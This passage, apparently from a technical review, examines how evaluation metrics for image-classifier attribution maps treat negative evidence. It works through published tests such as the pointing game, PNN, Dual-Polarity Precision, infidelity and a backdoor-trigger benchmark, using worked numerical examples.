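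The energy-based version uses the whole map. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) defines it as the sum of the values inside a box around the object, divided by the sum of all values. This works for positive maps, but a signed map with +5 inside the box and −4 outside has a total of 1 and a score of 5, or 500%. With −5 outside, the total is zero and the score is undefined. Clipping negative values to zero avoids this problem but discards the negative evidence.

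The grid pointing game includes the clipping in its definition. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, arrange four photographs of different classes in a 2 × 2 grid and compute a map for one of the classes. They use only photographs that the network classifies with at least 99% confidence. With $A^+(p)$ for the positive part of pixel $p$'s attribution, the score for photograph $i$ is

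$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p \in x_i} A^+(p)}{\sum_{j=1}^{4} \sum_{p \in x_j} A^+(p)}$$

A perfect map scores 1, and a map with the same positive value at every pixel scores 0.25. But a map would also score 1 if it gave the target photograph a total of +1 in a few pixels and −50 in the rest of its pixels, as long as no other photograph had a positive value.

If every value in the map is negative, the formula divides zero by zero. Rao and colleagues set the score to 0 in that case, and *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) uses the same rule. An entirely negative map therefore scores worse than a uniform positive one, even if its values are correct and the least negative ones are in the target photograph. If the same map were clipped to zero, leaving it blank, the Quantus pointing game would count it as a hit.

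Each grid contains three rivals to the target class, so the grids could reveal a lot about negative evidence. Rao and colleagues smoothed maps from gradient × input by averaging nearby pixels, and showed both positive and negative values for the network VGG11. With enough smoothing, the positive values gathered in the target photograph and the negative ones outside it. The score counts only the positive values. Negative values can still affect it indirectly, because they cancel positive ones during smoothing. Suppose two neighbouring pixels outside the target have values of +1 and −2. Before smoothing, the +1 lowers the score. After averaging, both pixels are −0.5 and neither lowers it.

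Smoothing these maps didn't help for ResNet18. Rao and colleagues attribute this to batch normalisation, which centres the values between layers around zero and so, in their view, scrambles the signs of the contributions. Adding batch normalisation to VGG11 led to similar results, which supports their explanation.

A stricter version called DiFull gives each photograph in the grid its own classification stage, so the other photographs can't affect its class score. Any nonzero value outside the target photograph is therefore certainly wrong. But the localisation score is calculated as before, so an incorrect negative value outside the target doesn't lower it.

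One localisation measure does count negative values, but it treats them as errors. This measure, which *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) calls "positive percentage", is the sum of the positive values inside the object's box divided by the sum of all absolute values there. If the box around an elephant contains +8 and −2, the result is 80%. But part of the elephant can correctly get a negative value if it helps a rival class more than it helps "elephant", and the measure then lowers the map's score even though the value is correct. It also ignores everything outside the box, so it misses any negative values on a zebra standing beside the elephant.

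## Tests built for the negative part of a map

The most direct test of a negative region is to remove it and see whether the class score rises. Ancona and colleagues did this pixel by pixel for a handwritten digit, Yi and colleagues did it for photographs with their mutual information maps, and Wang and Wang blurred the negative pixels in a photograph of a bird. The meaning of a rise depends on details that differ between these experiments, such as when to stop removing pixels and what to compare the result with.

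### A removal test that stops at zero

A fuller version of the test has five steps:

1. Compute the map for the class that the classifier predicts, and keep the unscaled values.
2. Remove the regions with values below zero, most negative first, and stop when none are left.
3. After each removal, record the logit, the log-odds and the probability of the class.
4. Remove equal areas from neutral regions and from random places, and record the same scores.
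5. Repeat all of this with several baselines.

Removing the lowest values first, explaining the predicted class, comparing with random maps and trying several baselines are published practices. Stopping at zero, recording three scores and using neutral regions as a control are inferred from the faults of existing tests. The combination is a proposal rather than an established test.

Removing only the patches with negative values distinguishes maps that insertion and deletion score equally. With the five patches of +3, +1, 0, 0 and −2 from the previous section, the correct map has one patch to remove, and removing it raises the logit from 2 to 4. A map that also marks the two neutral patches as negative has three to remove, and the last two removals leave the logit at 4. Adding 3 to every value in the correct map leaves no negative values, so there is nothing to remove.

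The stopping point makes sense only if zero in the map means "no effect". *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia, 2026) presents a method for very large images that repeatedly subdivides the regions whose removal changes the logit most. When this search finds small helpful regions, the final map usually gives everything else a value of zero or less. A removal test on such a map could delete most of the picture, including parts that have no effect or that help.

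The map should be for the predicted class, because a map for the true class is computed using the correct label. Suppose one patch adds 1.0 to the "elephant" logit relative to "zebra" and another subtracts 1.1, so the classifier narrowly predicts "zebra". Removing the evidence against "elephant" changes the prediction to "elephant", while removing the evidence against "zebra" leaves it as "zebra". In both cases the prediction matches the class chosen for the map, so using the true class would give 100% accuracy on such images even though the classifier can barely tell the two animals apart.

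Ancona and colleagues note that the class people explain is usually the correct one, so this problem could easily arise. Danese and colleagues explain the predicted class on ImageNet. A map for the true class is still useful for explaining why a classifier made a mistake, as long as nobody reports the higher accuracy as an improvement.

Recording several scores shows where a rise in the probability came from, because the probability can rise while the logit rises, falls or stays the same, as with the three imaginary classifiers in the first section. Testers should judge a map by the score it explains, so a fall in the logit doesn't refute a map of the log-odds. The probability is worth recording because users see it, but it can hide a large effect when it is close to 0 or 1.

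Random regions are a weak control. Removing one of the five patches at random changes the logit by −0.4 on average, because the helpful patches outweigh the harmful one. Removing a neutral patch changes it by 0, which is better than random, so a map that marks only neutral patches as negative would pass a test against random regions. Neutral regions are a stricter control and also measure the effect of the baseline. If removing the blue regions raises the log-odds by 0.8 and removing neutral regions of the same size and shape raises them by 0.3, only about 0.5 of the increase is evidence for the minus sign.

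A map can also score well because of where its regions lie. Danese and colleagues used a random map and a map that is brightest in the centre as controls. On photographs of industrial products with marked defects, the centre map had an AUROC of 0.688 for ranking defective pixels above the rest, and LIME had 0.656. Negative regions often lie near the edges, where removal may do little harm to the target object, so it seems sensible to add a control that removes the regions marked negative in another image's map.

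If the map compares each pixel with black, replacing pixels with black tests whether that comparison is accurate. If the score also rises with each of several other baselines, such as blur, local averages and generated content, this supports the broader claim that the region's presence lowers the score. For maps made by occlusion, using a new baseline also makes the test less circular.

Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, tried black, blur, noise and several other replacements, and reported that the trends in their results stayed the same. Picard and colleagues found that deletion rankings varied greatly with the baseline. The two experiments used different methods and measures, so even if results are stable in one test, other tests still need to be checked.

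The procedure catches blue regions that are actually neutral or helpful. It is less likely to find negative evidence that the map has missed, because the main test removes only what the map marks as negative. But if removing the regions used as a neutral control raises the score with every baseline, some of those regions probably count against the class.

### PNN and its three bands

PNN, the measure that accompanies MHE in *Making the Classification Explanation Faithful to the Confidence Score*, tests positive, negative and neutral regions separately. It scales the map from 0 to 1 and uses two thresholds, $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.1$ by default, to divide it into three bands:

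- $P_{dec}$ is the fall in confidence after hiding the regions from $a$ to 1, which should be positive evidence.
- $N_{inc}$ is the rise in confidence after hiding the regions from $b$ to $a$, which should be negative evidence.
- $N_{mid}$ is the change after hiding the regions below $b$, which should be neutral.

The published scores match the formula

$$\mathrm{PNN} = \frac{P_{dec} + N_{inc} - N_{mid} + 3}{5}$$

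A map whose regions have no effect would therefore score 0.6. The maximum for a single image is 0.8 if confidence is a probability $p$, because $P_{dec}$ can't exceed $p$ and $N_{inc}$ can't exceed $1-p$.

With the correct bands for the five patches, hiding the helpful patches lowers the probability from 0.881 to 0.119, so $P_{dec}$ is 0.762. Hiding the −2 patch raises it from 0.881 to 0.982, so $N_{inc}$ is 0.101. The ratio of $P_{dec}$ to $N_{inc}$ is 7.5, although the logit contributions, +4 and −2, differ in size by a factor of 2. PNN gives negative evidence too little weight when the classifier is confident. Measuring the changes in log-odds instead of probability would restore the ratio of 2 in this two-class example.

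The thresholds cause a larger problem because they place the values of harmful regions between those of neutral and helpful ones, while a signed map gives harmful regions the lowest values. The next table applies the PNN formula to several maps of the five patches, treating $N_{mid}$ as the size of the change.

| Map | Treated as positive | Treated as negative | Treated as neutral | PNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
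| Correct signed map, divided by sign | +3, +1 | −2 | 0, 0 | 0.773 |
| Correct signed map, min-max scaled | +3, +1 | 0, 0 | −2 | 0.732 |
| Clipped at zero | +3 | +1 | 0, 0, −2 | 0.672 |
| Absolute values | +3, −2 | +1 | 0, 0 | 0.600 |

After min-max scaling, the correct map's score drops by only 0.04, even though PNN fails to separate the negative patch from the neutral ones. Mixing helpful patches into the middle band lowers the score more. PNN is therefore better at detecting positive evidence in the negative band than a complete failure to find negative evidence.

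The published results suggest that the middle band does contain mostly positive evidence. These are some of the scores for VGG16 on ImageNet:

| Method | PNN | $P_{dec}$ | $N_{inc}$ | $N_{mid}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.595 | 0.690 | −0.515 | 0.203 |
| RISE | 0.631 | 0.713 | −0.423 | 0.134 |
| MHE | 0.619 | 0.696 | −0.475 | 0.123 |
| MHE-pro | 0.697 | 0.715 | −0.162 | 0.070 |

$N_{inc}$ should be above zero, but for all 14 methods it is below zero on VGG16 and on three of the other four networks, meaning that hiding the supposedly negative band lowered the confidence. MHE-pro has the highest PNN here mainly because hiding its middle band lowered the confidence least, which isn't the same as finding negative evidence. On the remaining network, CLIP, some methods have an $N_{inc}$ above zero, but several of these values exceed 1, so they can't be changes in a probability and aren't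 comparable with the rest.

The supplement acknowledges that most methods rank regions by relative importance and don't divide their maps into these three bands. It finds that PNN depends strongly on $a$ and hardly at all on $b$, and recommends setting $a$ between 0.3 and 0.5. It also warns that PNN may not suit methods that give some negative regions values similar to those of positive ones. MHE does this, so the warning applies to the method PNN was introduced with.

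The supplement describes RISE as suitable for PNN because masks with a lot of negative evidence get low weights. But these low weights push harmful regions to the bottom of the map, below the neutral ones. If RISE gives the elephant 0.45, the grass 0.35 and the zebra 0.30, scaling turns these values into 1, 0.33 and 0. PNN then treats the grass as negative and the zebra as neutral. For any method that keeps signs, it would be better to drop the thresholds and count everything clearly below zero as negative.

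### Dual-Polarity Precision and the expert's mask

Dual-Polarity Precision (DPP) rewards negative values for being in the right place, unlike most localisation measures, which ignore them. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, compare each map with a mask in which an expert has outlined the relevant object or diseased area. If $A^+$ and $A^-$ are the sizes of the positive and negative values and $G$ is the area inside the mask, then

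$$P_{pos} = \frac{\sum_{p \in G} A^+(p)}{\sum_{p} A^+(p)}, \qquad P_{neg} = \frac{\sum_{p \notin G} A^-(p)}{\sum_{p} A^-(p)}, \qquad \mathrm{DPP} = \frac{P_{pos} + P_{neg}}{2}$$

(The published version adds a small constant to each denominator to prevent division by zero.) A map scores 1 if all its positive values are inside the mask and all its negative values are outside.

DPP assumes that evidence against the class lies outside the mask. This is reasonable when the opposing evidence is another animal, but wrong when part of the target object counts against the class, like the horns of the ox that a classifier mistook for a hartebeest. DPP also can't distinguish negative evidence from neutral background. A map that copies the mask, with +1 inside and −1 outside, gets a perfect score without using the classifier.

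Cedro and Chlebus tested 11 networks and five attribution methods on two chest X-ray datasets and one dataset of pet photographs, using 600 images per network and dataset. The table gives the range across the networks. They ran Grad-CAM with its final ReLU, so its maps had no negative values and could score at most 0.5.

| Method | COVID-19 X-rays | Pets | Collapsed-lung X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
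| Plain gradient, integrated gradients and GradientSHAP | 0.495–0.503 | 0.496–0.504 | 0.499–0.502 |
| Feature permutation | 0.478–0.614 | 0.453–0.509 | 0.494–0.502 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.097–0.149 | 0.155–0.225 | 0.007–0.010 |

The gradient methods all score 0.5, the same as a random signed map. Cedro and Chlebus conclude that DPP is theoretically sound but hardly distinguishes between these methods. Their baseline of 0 for Grad-CAM is too low, because a random map with only positive values would have a $P_{pos}$ equal to the mask's share of the image and a $P_{neg}$ of zero. The masks cover 18.1%, 29.7% and 1.4% of the image on average, so the chance scores are half those shares, or about 0.09, 0.15 and 0.007. Some of the Grad-CAM results are barely above these scores.

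A DPP of 0.5 does not mean that a map ignores the object. The formula can also be written as

$$\mathrm{DPP} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\left(\text{share of positive values inside} - \text{share of negative values inside}\right)$$

where each share is weighted by size. If 60% of the red and 60% of the blue lie on the object, the score is 0.5, just as it is when both are spread evenly over the picture. The gradient methods probably score 0.5 because red and blue alternate from pixel to pixel, which would fit the noisy signs that Ancona and colleagues found on Inception V3.

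Feature permutation is the only method that clearly exceeds 0.5. It replaces 16 × 16 pixel patches with the corresponding patches from other images and measures the effect, so it avoids pixel-level noise. Its best result is 0.614, for a DenseNet-169 on the COVID-19 X-rays. On pets, its results are mostly close to chance, and its result for one network is 0.453.

The study mainly tested whether larger networks produce better maps. It ran 90 statistical comparisons of networks from the same family, using either DPP or a measure based only on the ranking of pixels. The difference was significant in 42 comparisons, and the largest network scored best in 11 of those. The effects were mostly small or negligible. This is fair evidence that size does not reliably improve localisation. However, the DPP scores for gradient methods are all close to chance, so they provide little evidence about whether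 larger networks give more accurate signs.

DPP detects reversed signs. A reversed map always scores one minus the original, so reversing every value changes a score of 0.614 to 0.386. DPP also detects negative values scattered over the annotated object. However, a small mask limits how much correctly placed negative values can raise the score. With a mask that covers 1.4% of the image, a random map already has a $P_{neg}$ of 0.986, so placing every negative value outside the mask adds only 0.007 to the DPP.

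### Measures that use the values themselves

A test can also compare the size of each value with the size of the change it predicts. Sensitivity-n, which Ancona and colleagues proposed, requires the attributions of any $n$ features to add up to the effect of removing them together:

$$\sum_{i \in R} A_i = S(x) - S(x \text{ with } R \text{ at baseline}) \qquad \text{for every set } R \text{ of } n \text{ features}$$

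When $n = 1$, this is the definition of occlusion, and when $n$ is the total number of features, it is completeness. The values in between have too many sets to test them all, so Ancona and colleagues drew 100 random sets of each size for each input, computed the correlation between the two sides of the equation, and averaged it over 1,000 inputs.

The correlation is a weaker test than the equation because it doesn't depend on where zero is. Adding 3 to every attribution adds $3n$ to the sum for every set of size $n$, which leaves the correlation unchanged. A map with no negative values can therefore have a perfect correlation. Computing one correlation over sets of different sizes, or also reporting the average error, would reveal the shift.

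Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, measures the error directly. For a random change $I$ to the image and an explanation $\Phi$, it is

$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\left[\left(I \cdot \Phi - \big(S(x) - S(x - I)\big)\right)^2\right]$$

Here $I \cdot \Phi$ is the change in score that the explanation predicts. When patches are removed, and the map already includes each patch's difference from the baseline, the predicted drop is the sum of the removed patches' attributions. Removing a patch with an attribution of −2 should therefore raise the score by 2, so a wrong sign on a strong patch produces a large error.

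Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS) also uses the sizes of the values, but not their signs. Walker, Simon and colleagues, in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, introduced it in 2024 because insertion and deletion give the same score to a map after someone adds a constant to it. MAS compares the model's response with the share of the map's total that the test has used so far:

$$D_k = \frac{\sum_{i \le k} |A_i|}{\sum_i |A_i|}$$

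The insertion version takes the area under the response curve and subtracts a penalty, the area between that curve and $D$. In one example, a photograph of a warplane, integrated gradients with a lot of noise had a response area of 0.992 and a penalty of 0.183, for a final score of 0.809. Guided backpropagation, which gave a cleaner map, had a response area of 0.975 and a penalty of 0.067, for a higher final score of 0.908.

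The absolute values in $D$ are one problem for negative evidence. Another is that MAS keeps the response curve from falling, which removes the drop at the end of an insertion curve, where harmful patches are inserted. This table compares the three measures on the five patches. The correlation is the same for every set size from 1 to 4, infidelity removes one random patch at a time, and the MAS scores are based on the assumption that the response curve keeps its highest value so far.

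| Map | Sensitivity-n correlation (higher is better) | Infidelity (lower is better) | MAS insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct signed map | 1.00 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Neutral patches marked as −1 | 0.96 | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| Correct map with 3 added to every value | 1.00 | 9.0 | 0.63 |
| Clipped at zero | 0.89 | 0.8 | 0.85 |
| Absolute values | 0.38 | 3.2 | 0.77 |
| All signs reversed | −1.00 | 11.2 | 0.10 |

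MAS scores the clipped map much higher than the correct one. The blue patch increases the map's total but doesn't raise the response curve, so MAS penalizes it as noise. (Walker and colleagues describe the pixel order as descending magnitude. If that means absolute value, the correct map gets 0.77, still below the clipped one.) MAS can detect values of either colour on neutral regions, but someone using it to choose a method would tend to pick one that discards negative evidence.

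Infidelity is the only one of the three that ranks the correct map first without a tie, but it also penalises a map for being in the wrong units. A map with correct signs but doubled values has an infidelity of 2.8, worse than the clipped map's 0.8. Many maps have no meaningful units, so it is fairer to multiply each map by the single positive number that gives the smallest error before comparing them, which leaves every sign unchanged.

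For photographs, the random sets should be patches or superpixels, because scattered pixels rarely cover enough of a rival object. Strong positive regions can also dominate an average over the whole picture. Drawing some sets only from regions with negative attribution, and reporting their error separately, would make infidelity a test of the negative part.

### Testing the evidence for a rival class

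Contrastive measures ask whether a map identifies what separates one class from another. Elisha and colleagues propose four, and the one most useful for negative evidence is the Contrastive Contrastivity Score (CCS). Class $A$ is the prediction, and $B$ is the highest-scoring other class from the same group, such as "convertible" for a photograph of a sports car. The test takes a map of what favours $B$ over $A$, blacks out its highest values in steps from 10% to 90% of the image, and measures

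$$\mathrm{CCS} = \mathrm{AUC}_\alpha\left[p_A(x_\alpha) - p_B(x_\alpha)\right]$$

where $x_\alpha$ is the image without the highest fraction $\alpha$ of the map. In a signed map of the difference between the logits of $A$ and $B$, the regions that favour $B$ are the negative ones. CCS therefore removes the negative evidence first and checks whether the predicted class gains a larger lead.

For Classifier A from the first section, "elephant" leads "zebra" by 0.05 in the full photograph and by 0.86 with the zebra covered. If a map wrongly placed the evidence for "zebra" on neutral grass, the lead would stay at 0.05 in the early steps, so CCS would reveal the mistake.

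CCS would not catch neutral regions marked as negative, as long as they come after the real negative evidence in the ranking, because it uses only the order of the values and continues long after the regions marked negative. It also measures the lead rather than the change in the lead, so an image with a confident prediction contributes a high value even if the map is poor. A version for signed maps could stop at zero, subtract the original lead and use logits instead of probabilities.

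The other three measures mostly test supporting evidence. The first removes what distinguishes a class from the rest of its group and checks whether the class loses probability while the others gain. The second does the same for two groups, such as cars and trucks, and the third removes what supports a whole group. Using a contrastive measure for negative evidence would require reversing the map or swapping the classes.

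On ImageNet with ResNet-50, iterated integrated attributions, a method that combines gradients from several layers, had a CCS of 25.07. A contrastive version of Grad-CAM scored 22.64, and integrated gradients scored 13.48. Elisha and colleagues attribute the integrated gradients score to diffuse maps that highlight many irrelevant regions. Their main comparison has no random map, so it is hard to tell how much of each score comes from the lead the class already had.

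They also argue for CCS because an older contrastive measure, CDROP, ranked iterated integrated attributions only third, which they found inconsistent with that method's focused maps. This is weak support for CCS, since it assumes that the method should have ranked first, and three of the four researchers had helped develop the method. They have a stronger objection to CAUC, another older measure, which multiplies the class probabilities. A map can therefore get a misleading score when the rival class starts with a low probability, even if the map correctly identifies the regions that support that class.

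## How far a minus sign can be trusted

Changing an image and measuring the score can support a minus sign, but the result always depends partly on how the tester changed the image. Some researchers reduce this uncertainty by building a classifier, or planting a feature in one, so they know in advance which parts of an image matter.

### Exact evidence in optical and quantum classifiers

Tongloy and Jomtarak (2026), in *Seeing Why*, designed image classifiers that run on light or on quantum bits (qubits). Each classifier transforms the encoded picture linearly, and the final measurement squares the result. A class's measured probability is therefore a quadratic function of the encoded values, which makes an exact division possible. If $P$ is the probability of the class and $b$ is the share it would get from an input with no information (about 0.1 with ten classes), the evidence of the encoded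 value $a(x)$ is

$$e(x) = \frac{a(x)\,\mathrm{Re}[(Ma)(x)]}{Z}, \qquad \sum_x e(x) = P - b$$

Here $M$ is a matrix describing how the classifier combines the values for this class, Re takes the real part, and $Z$ is the fraction of the light that reaches the detectors. Negative evidence pushes the probability of the class below $b$. The encoding subtracts the picture's mean colour from every pixel, so a dark detail counts as much as a bright one, and a pixel of exactly the mean colour gets zero.

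The division is exact but not unique. With $Z$ held fixed, it gives the same values as integrated gradients from a zero baseline and as Shapley values. A region's evidence is the average of the drop in score after removing the region and the score of the region alone. If a region scores 3 alone, but removing it raises the picture's score by 1, its evidence is (−1 + 3)/2 = +1. An exact map would colour this region red, while occlusion would colour it blue. For a single pixel the difference should rarely matter, because the pixel's score alone is tiny and its evidence is about half the effect of removing it.

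Tongloy and Jomtarak tested the pixel ranking on 300 photographs, each 32 × 32 pixels, of ten kinds of object, in simulations of one optical and one qubit classifier. They deleted pixels by replacing them with the picture's mean colour. The table shows the accuracy in per cent. Before any deletion, accuracy was 73.0% for the optical classifier and 56.3% for the qubit classifier.

| Order of deletion | Optical, 2% deleted | Optical, 5% | Optical, 20% | Qubit, 2% deleted | Qubit, 5% | Qubit, 20% |
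|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most negative first | 89.7 | 97.3 | 99.7 | 77.3 | 94.0 | 100.0 |
| Random | 72.2 | 70.6 | 59.2 | 56.0 | 55.6 | 50.7 |
| Most positive first | 36.3 | 8.7 | 0.3 | 20.7 | 4.7 | 0.0 |

Deleting the most negative 5% of the pixels, about 51 of 1,024, reduced the optical classifier's errors from 81 pictures to 8.

However, this ranking used the evidence for the correct class, even on pictures that the classifier got wrong. The rise shows that the deleted pixels had been counting against the correct class. As Tongloy and Jomtarak point out, deleting them isn't a way to improve the classifier, because choosing the pixels requires knowing the correct class. A useful control would rank the pixels by their evidence for an arbitrary wrong class. If deleting the most negative ones made the classifier choose that class almost as often, the 97.3% would mainly show how easily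 a few dozen pixels can push this classifier towards any class.

They also ranked the pixels by their evidence for the classifier's own answer, which doesn't require the label. Deleting the most negative pixels in this ranking never changed an answer, even at 20%, and it widened the answer's lead over the other classes. The wider lead is more informative, since deleting neutral pixels should also leave the answer unchanged. But they don't state how much the lead grew or compare the increase with the effect of deleting neutral pixels. The test is also partly circular, because the evidence is calculated against the same mean colour that replaces the deleted pixels.

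The experiment doesn't show that exact maps find negative evidence better than other methods, because Tongloy and Jomtarak report the most-negative-first order only for their own maps. For positive evidence, occlusion and gradient × input did about as well as the exact maps, while the plain gradient did much worse, leaving the optical classifier with an accuracy of 65.0% after deletion of the top 5%. Gradient × input would probably match the exact maps on negative evidence too, because it equals twice the exact evidence when $Z$ is fixed.

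Retraining wouldn't settle the question here, because the map reveals the label. A logistic regression given only the positions of the missing pixels correctly classified 90–98% of the test pictures.

A different check gives stronger evidence that the signs depend on what the classifier has learned. Tongloy and Jomtarak shuffled all the trained parameters in the classifiers and computed the maps again. The signed maps from before and after shuffling had a correlation of 0.00, but their absolute values still had a correlation of about 0.34. The positive evidence also still tended to lie on the object. So the location of strong values partly reflects the picture and its encoding, and a map can look sensible even when the classifier has learned nothing.

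Negative values also depend on the training run. Maps from optical classifiers trained with different random starting values agreed little pixel by pixel. When Tongloy and Jomtarak added up the evidence in each quarter of the picture, the median correlation rose to 0.89 for the optical classifiers, but only to 0.56 for the qubit ones. A negative pixel may therefore be correct for one classifier and be almost no guide to another with similar accuracy. A claim about a zebra should be based on the sum of the values over the whole animal.

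Even the sum over all pixels can mislead. The encoding stores the picture's mean colours separately, and the pixel maps omit their evidence because it belongs to no pixel. For 26% of the pictures in the optical case, this omitted evidence was larger in magnitude than $P - b$.

Signs were also reasonably reliable when measured on real hardware. Tongloy and Jomtarak ran part of the processing on an ordinary computer, then used an IBM quantum computer to measure the evidence in each quarter of 30 randomly chosen test pictures. The measured signs matched the exact ones for 88% of the quarters, only 15 percentage points more than if every quarter had been called positive.

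These classifiers are small and unusually simple, and a small convolutional network was more accurate on the same photographs (85.4%). The results are also exploratory, because Tongloy and Jomtarak changed how they cropped the photographs after looking at maps of the test set. Still, the results show that negative values can be informative when the classifier is simple enough for an exact calculation.

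### Networks with hand-set weights

Ordinary networks don't allow such a calculation. Designing a dataset with known features doesn't fully solve the problem, because a network may learn to use only some of them. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on two pictures, each with one object in the centre and another near the edge. The network classified both pictures correctly. When tested on the objects separately, it still classified the edge objects correctly but did no better than guessing on the central ones. A map that highlighted both objects would have misrepresented the network's behaviour, even though it matched the design of the data.

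They therefore set the weights of another network by hand. It names the colour with the most pixels in images that contain patches of four colours on a dark grey background. The network recognises each colour, counts its pixels and uses the count as that colour's logit. In the known correct attribution, pixels of the winning colour get +1, pixels of the other three colours get −1, and the background gets 0.

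In Zhang and colleagues' main comparison, only integrated gradients, occlusion and DeepSHAP, a variant of DeepLIFT based on Shapley values, produced negative values. DeepSHAP found the coloured pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. It passed the test, which required an $F_1$-score (a combination of precision and recall) of at least 0.5, when they ignored the signs, but failed when they tested either the positive or the negative pixels alone. Its map of a real photograph, made with VGG16, showed a similar pattern, with opposite signs on neighbouring pixels of similar colour.

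The baseline may explain part of this failure. Zhang and colleagues ran DeepSHAP with a baseline of 0 (black), while the background has a brightness of 20 on a scale from 0 to 255. The two shades look almost the same to a person, but black activates extra channels in the network that react unpredictably to any colour other than the background and the four target colours. These channels imitate how a trained network may behave on unfamiliar images.

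Integrated gradients passed the test with the true background colour as its baseline but failed with black. With black, it gave random positive and negative values to the background, which has no effect on the count, so this negative evidence came entirely from the choice of baseline. DeepSHAP may have had the same problem. It rose from sixth to second of eight methods on sensitivity-n in a version of the network that Zhang and colleagues describe as free of the unpredictable reaction. But sensitivity-n also replaces pixels with black, so the improvement could come partly from the test.

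The known answer in *AttributionLab* has a weakness of its own, because the correct sign depends on the score. Suppose the four colours have 300, 200, 100 and 50 pixels. Removing one pixel of a losing colour has the following effects:

| Score of the winning colour | Pixel of the 200-pixel colour | Pixel of the 100-pixel colour |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | No change | No change |
| Probability | Almost no change, because it is already nearly 1 | Almost no change |
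| Log-odds | Rises by 1 | Almost no change |
| Winner's logit minus the sum of the others | Rises by 1 | Rises by 1 |

Only the last score gives every losing pixel an attribution of −1. Zhang and colleagues ran occlusion on the logit, where the correct attribution for these pixels is 0, so their test would mark a correct result as wrong. The test can still detect errors on the background, which should get 0 whatever the score. For the losing colours, a better test would calculate the correct attribution separately for each score, which is easy when the network only counts.

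Because the correct answer was known, they could also check other tests of faithfulness. They ranked eight methods by how well each found the pixels of the winning colour, then compared this ranking with those from three removal tests. The rank correlation was 0.02 for insertion, 0.47 for deletion and 0.65 for sensitivity-n. In the version without the unpredictable reaction, the correlations rose to 0.42, 0.61 and 0.81. This suggests that unfamiliar images distort removal tests, but part of the increase may come from a change in the methods' ranking, which in the second version was based on all coloured pixels instead of only those of the winning colour.

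### A planted trigger

In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) tested attribution maps on a trained network with a planted feature whose effect was known. They added a pattern, called a trigger, to some training images and labelled those images with a class of their choice. The trained network then switched to that class whenever it detected the trigger. To test a map for the planted class, they restored the highest-ranked pixels to their values in a clean copy of the image. A good map should rank the trigger's pixels highest, so restoring them should bring back the original prediction.

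The replacement pixels come from the same photograph without the trigger, so they look more natural than black squares. Yang and colleagues used this setup to compare original attributions with their absolute values for nine methods and three image collections. They restored as many pixels as the trigger covered, then measured how many of those pixels belonged to the trigger and how often the trigger still worked.

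The benchmark takes absolute values for plain gradient methods, which is reasonable because a trigger can make some pixels brighter and others darker, so its gradients can have either sign. Suppose two trigger pixels have gradients of +0.5 and −0.9, and all other pixels are close to zero. Ranking the pixels by absolute value puts both at the top, while ranking them by signed value puts the second at the bottom.

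But the trigger is evidence for the planted class, so the comparison can't show whether negative values identify evidence against a class. A small change would let the benchmark test this. The tester could explain the original class, whose probability the trigger lowers, and check whether the trigger appears blue in the map. Comparing the original class's scores with and without the trigger would show whether the correct sign is negative for the logit, the log-odds or both. Yang and colleagues already measure how much the original class's score recovers when the pixels are restored, so most of the necessary data would exist.

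### Reading negative scores in logical data

*Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (Schwenke and Atzmueller, 2025) tries three interpretations of negative scores. It uses logical formulas rather than images. The formulas connect inputs with AND, OR and XOR (exactly one input is true), and some inputs never affect the result. Schwenke and Atzmueller could generate every possible combination of inputs, so they could check that a network classified all of them correctly. The main results come from networks that reached 100% accuracy on held-out combinations.

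They counted an error whenever an input needed for the answer scored below the highest-scoring irrelevant input. For each of 14 methods, they then selected the interpretation with the fewest errors:

| Best interpretation | Methods |
|---|---|
| Scores as given | Attention, three versions of LRP for transformers, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, SHAP-IQ |
| Negative scores set to zero | Full LRP, DeepLIFT, Kernel SHAP, feature permutation |
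| Absolute values | Integrated gradients, deconvolution, Guided Grad-CAM |

Attention weights are never negative, and neither are Grad-CAM maps after the usual ReLU, so all three interpretations give the same result for them. The table therefore doesn't show that seven methods produce reliable negative values.

The second row also needs care, because the success of clipping for Kernel SHAP and DeepLIFT is only weak evidence that their negative values were just noise. If ties don't count as errors, clipping can remove errors but never add any. Suppose a needed input scores −2 and the highest irrelevant input scores −1, which is an error. Clipping sets both scores to zero, so the error disappears even though the scores no longer distinguish the two inputs.

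The result for absolute values is more informative. It suggests that some inputs the network needed had strongly negative values under integrated gradients, so a reader who ignored negative values would have missed them. It doesn't establish that these inputs counted against the answer, because the measure tests only whether an input matters.

Schwenke and Atzmueller also recall that many methods in their earlier experiments gave irrelevant inputs scores that were above zero or varied strongly. A slightly negative value in a photograph's attribution map may therefore mean nothing. One way to choose a threshold is to collect the values the same method gives to regions whose removal has no effect, and treat a region as negative only if its value is clearly below their range.

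### A correct sign that says nothing about the class

In 2014, Haufe and colleagues used simple linear examples from brain imaging to show that a model can give a large weight to a measurement that has no statistical relation to what the model predicts. The model uses this measurement, which statisticians call a suppressor variable, to remove noise from another one.

Suppose one patch of a photograph shows an object and another shows a bare wall. The object's brightness depends on its class, through a signal $s$, and on the lighting, $d$. The wall's brightness depends only on the lighting:

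$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

The best score is $x_1 - x_2$, because it equals $s$. The classifier needs the wall even though the wall's brightness is unrelated to the class. If $s$ is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the lighting follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a classifier that uses only the object is right 84% of the time, while one that also uses the wall is always right.

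The wall contributes $-x_2$ to the score, relative to a baseline of zero. For two photographs of the same class ($s = 1$) in different light, this gives:

| | Bright light, $d = 0.5$ | Dim light, $d = -0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Object patch, $x_1$ | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Wall patch, $x_2$ | 0.5 | −0.5 |
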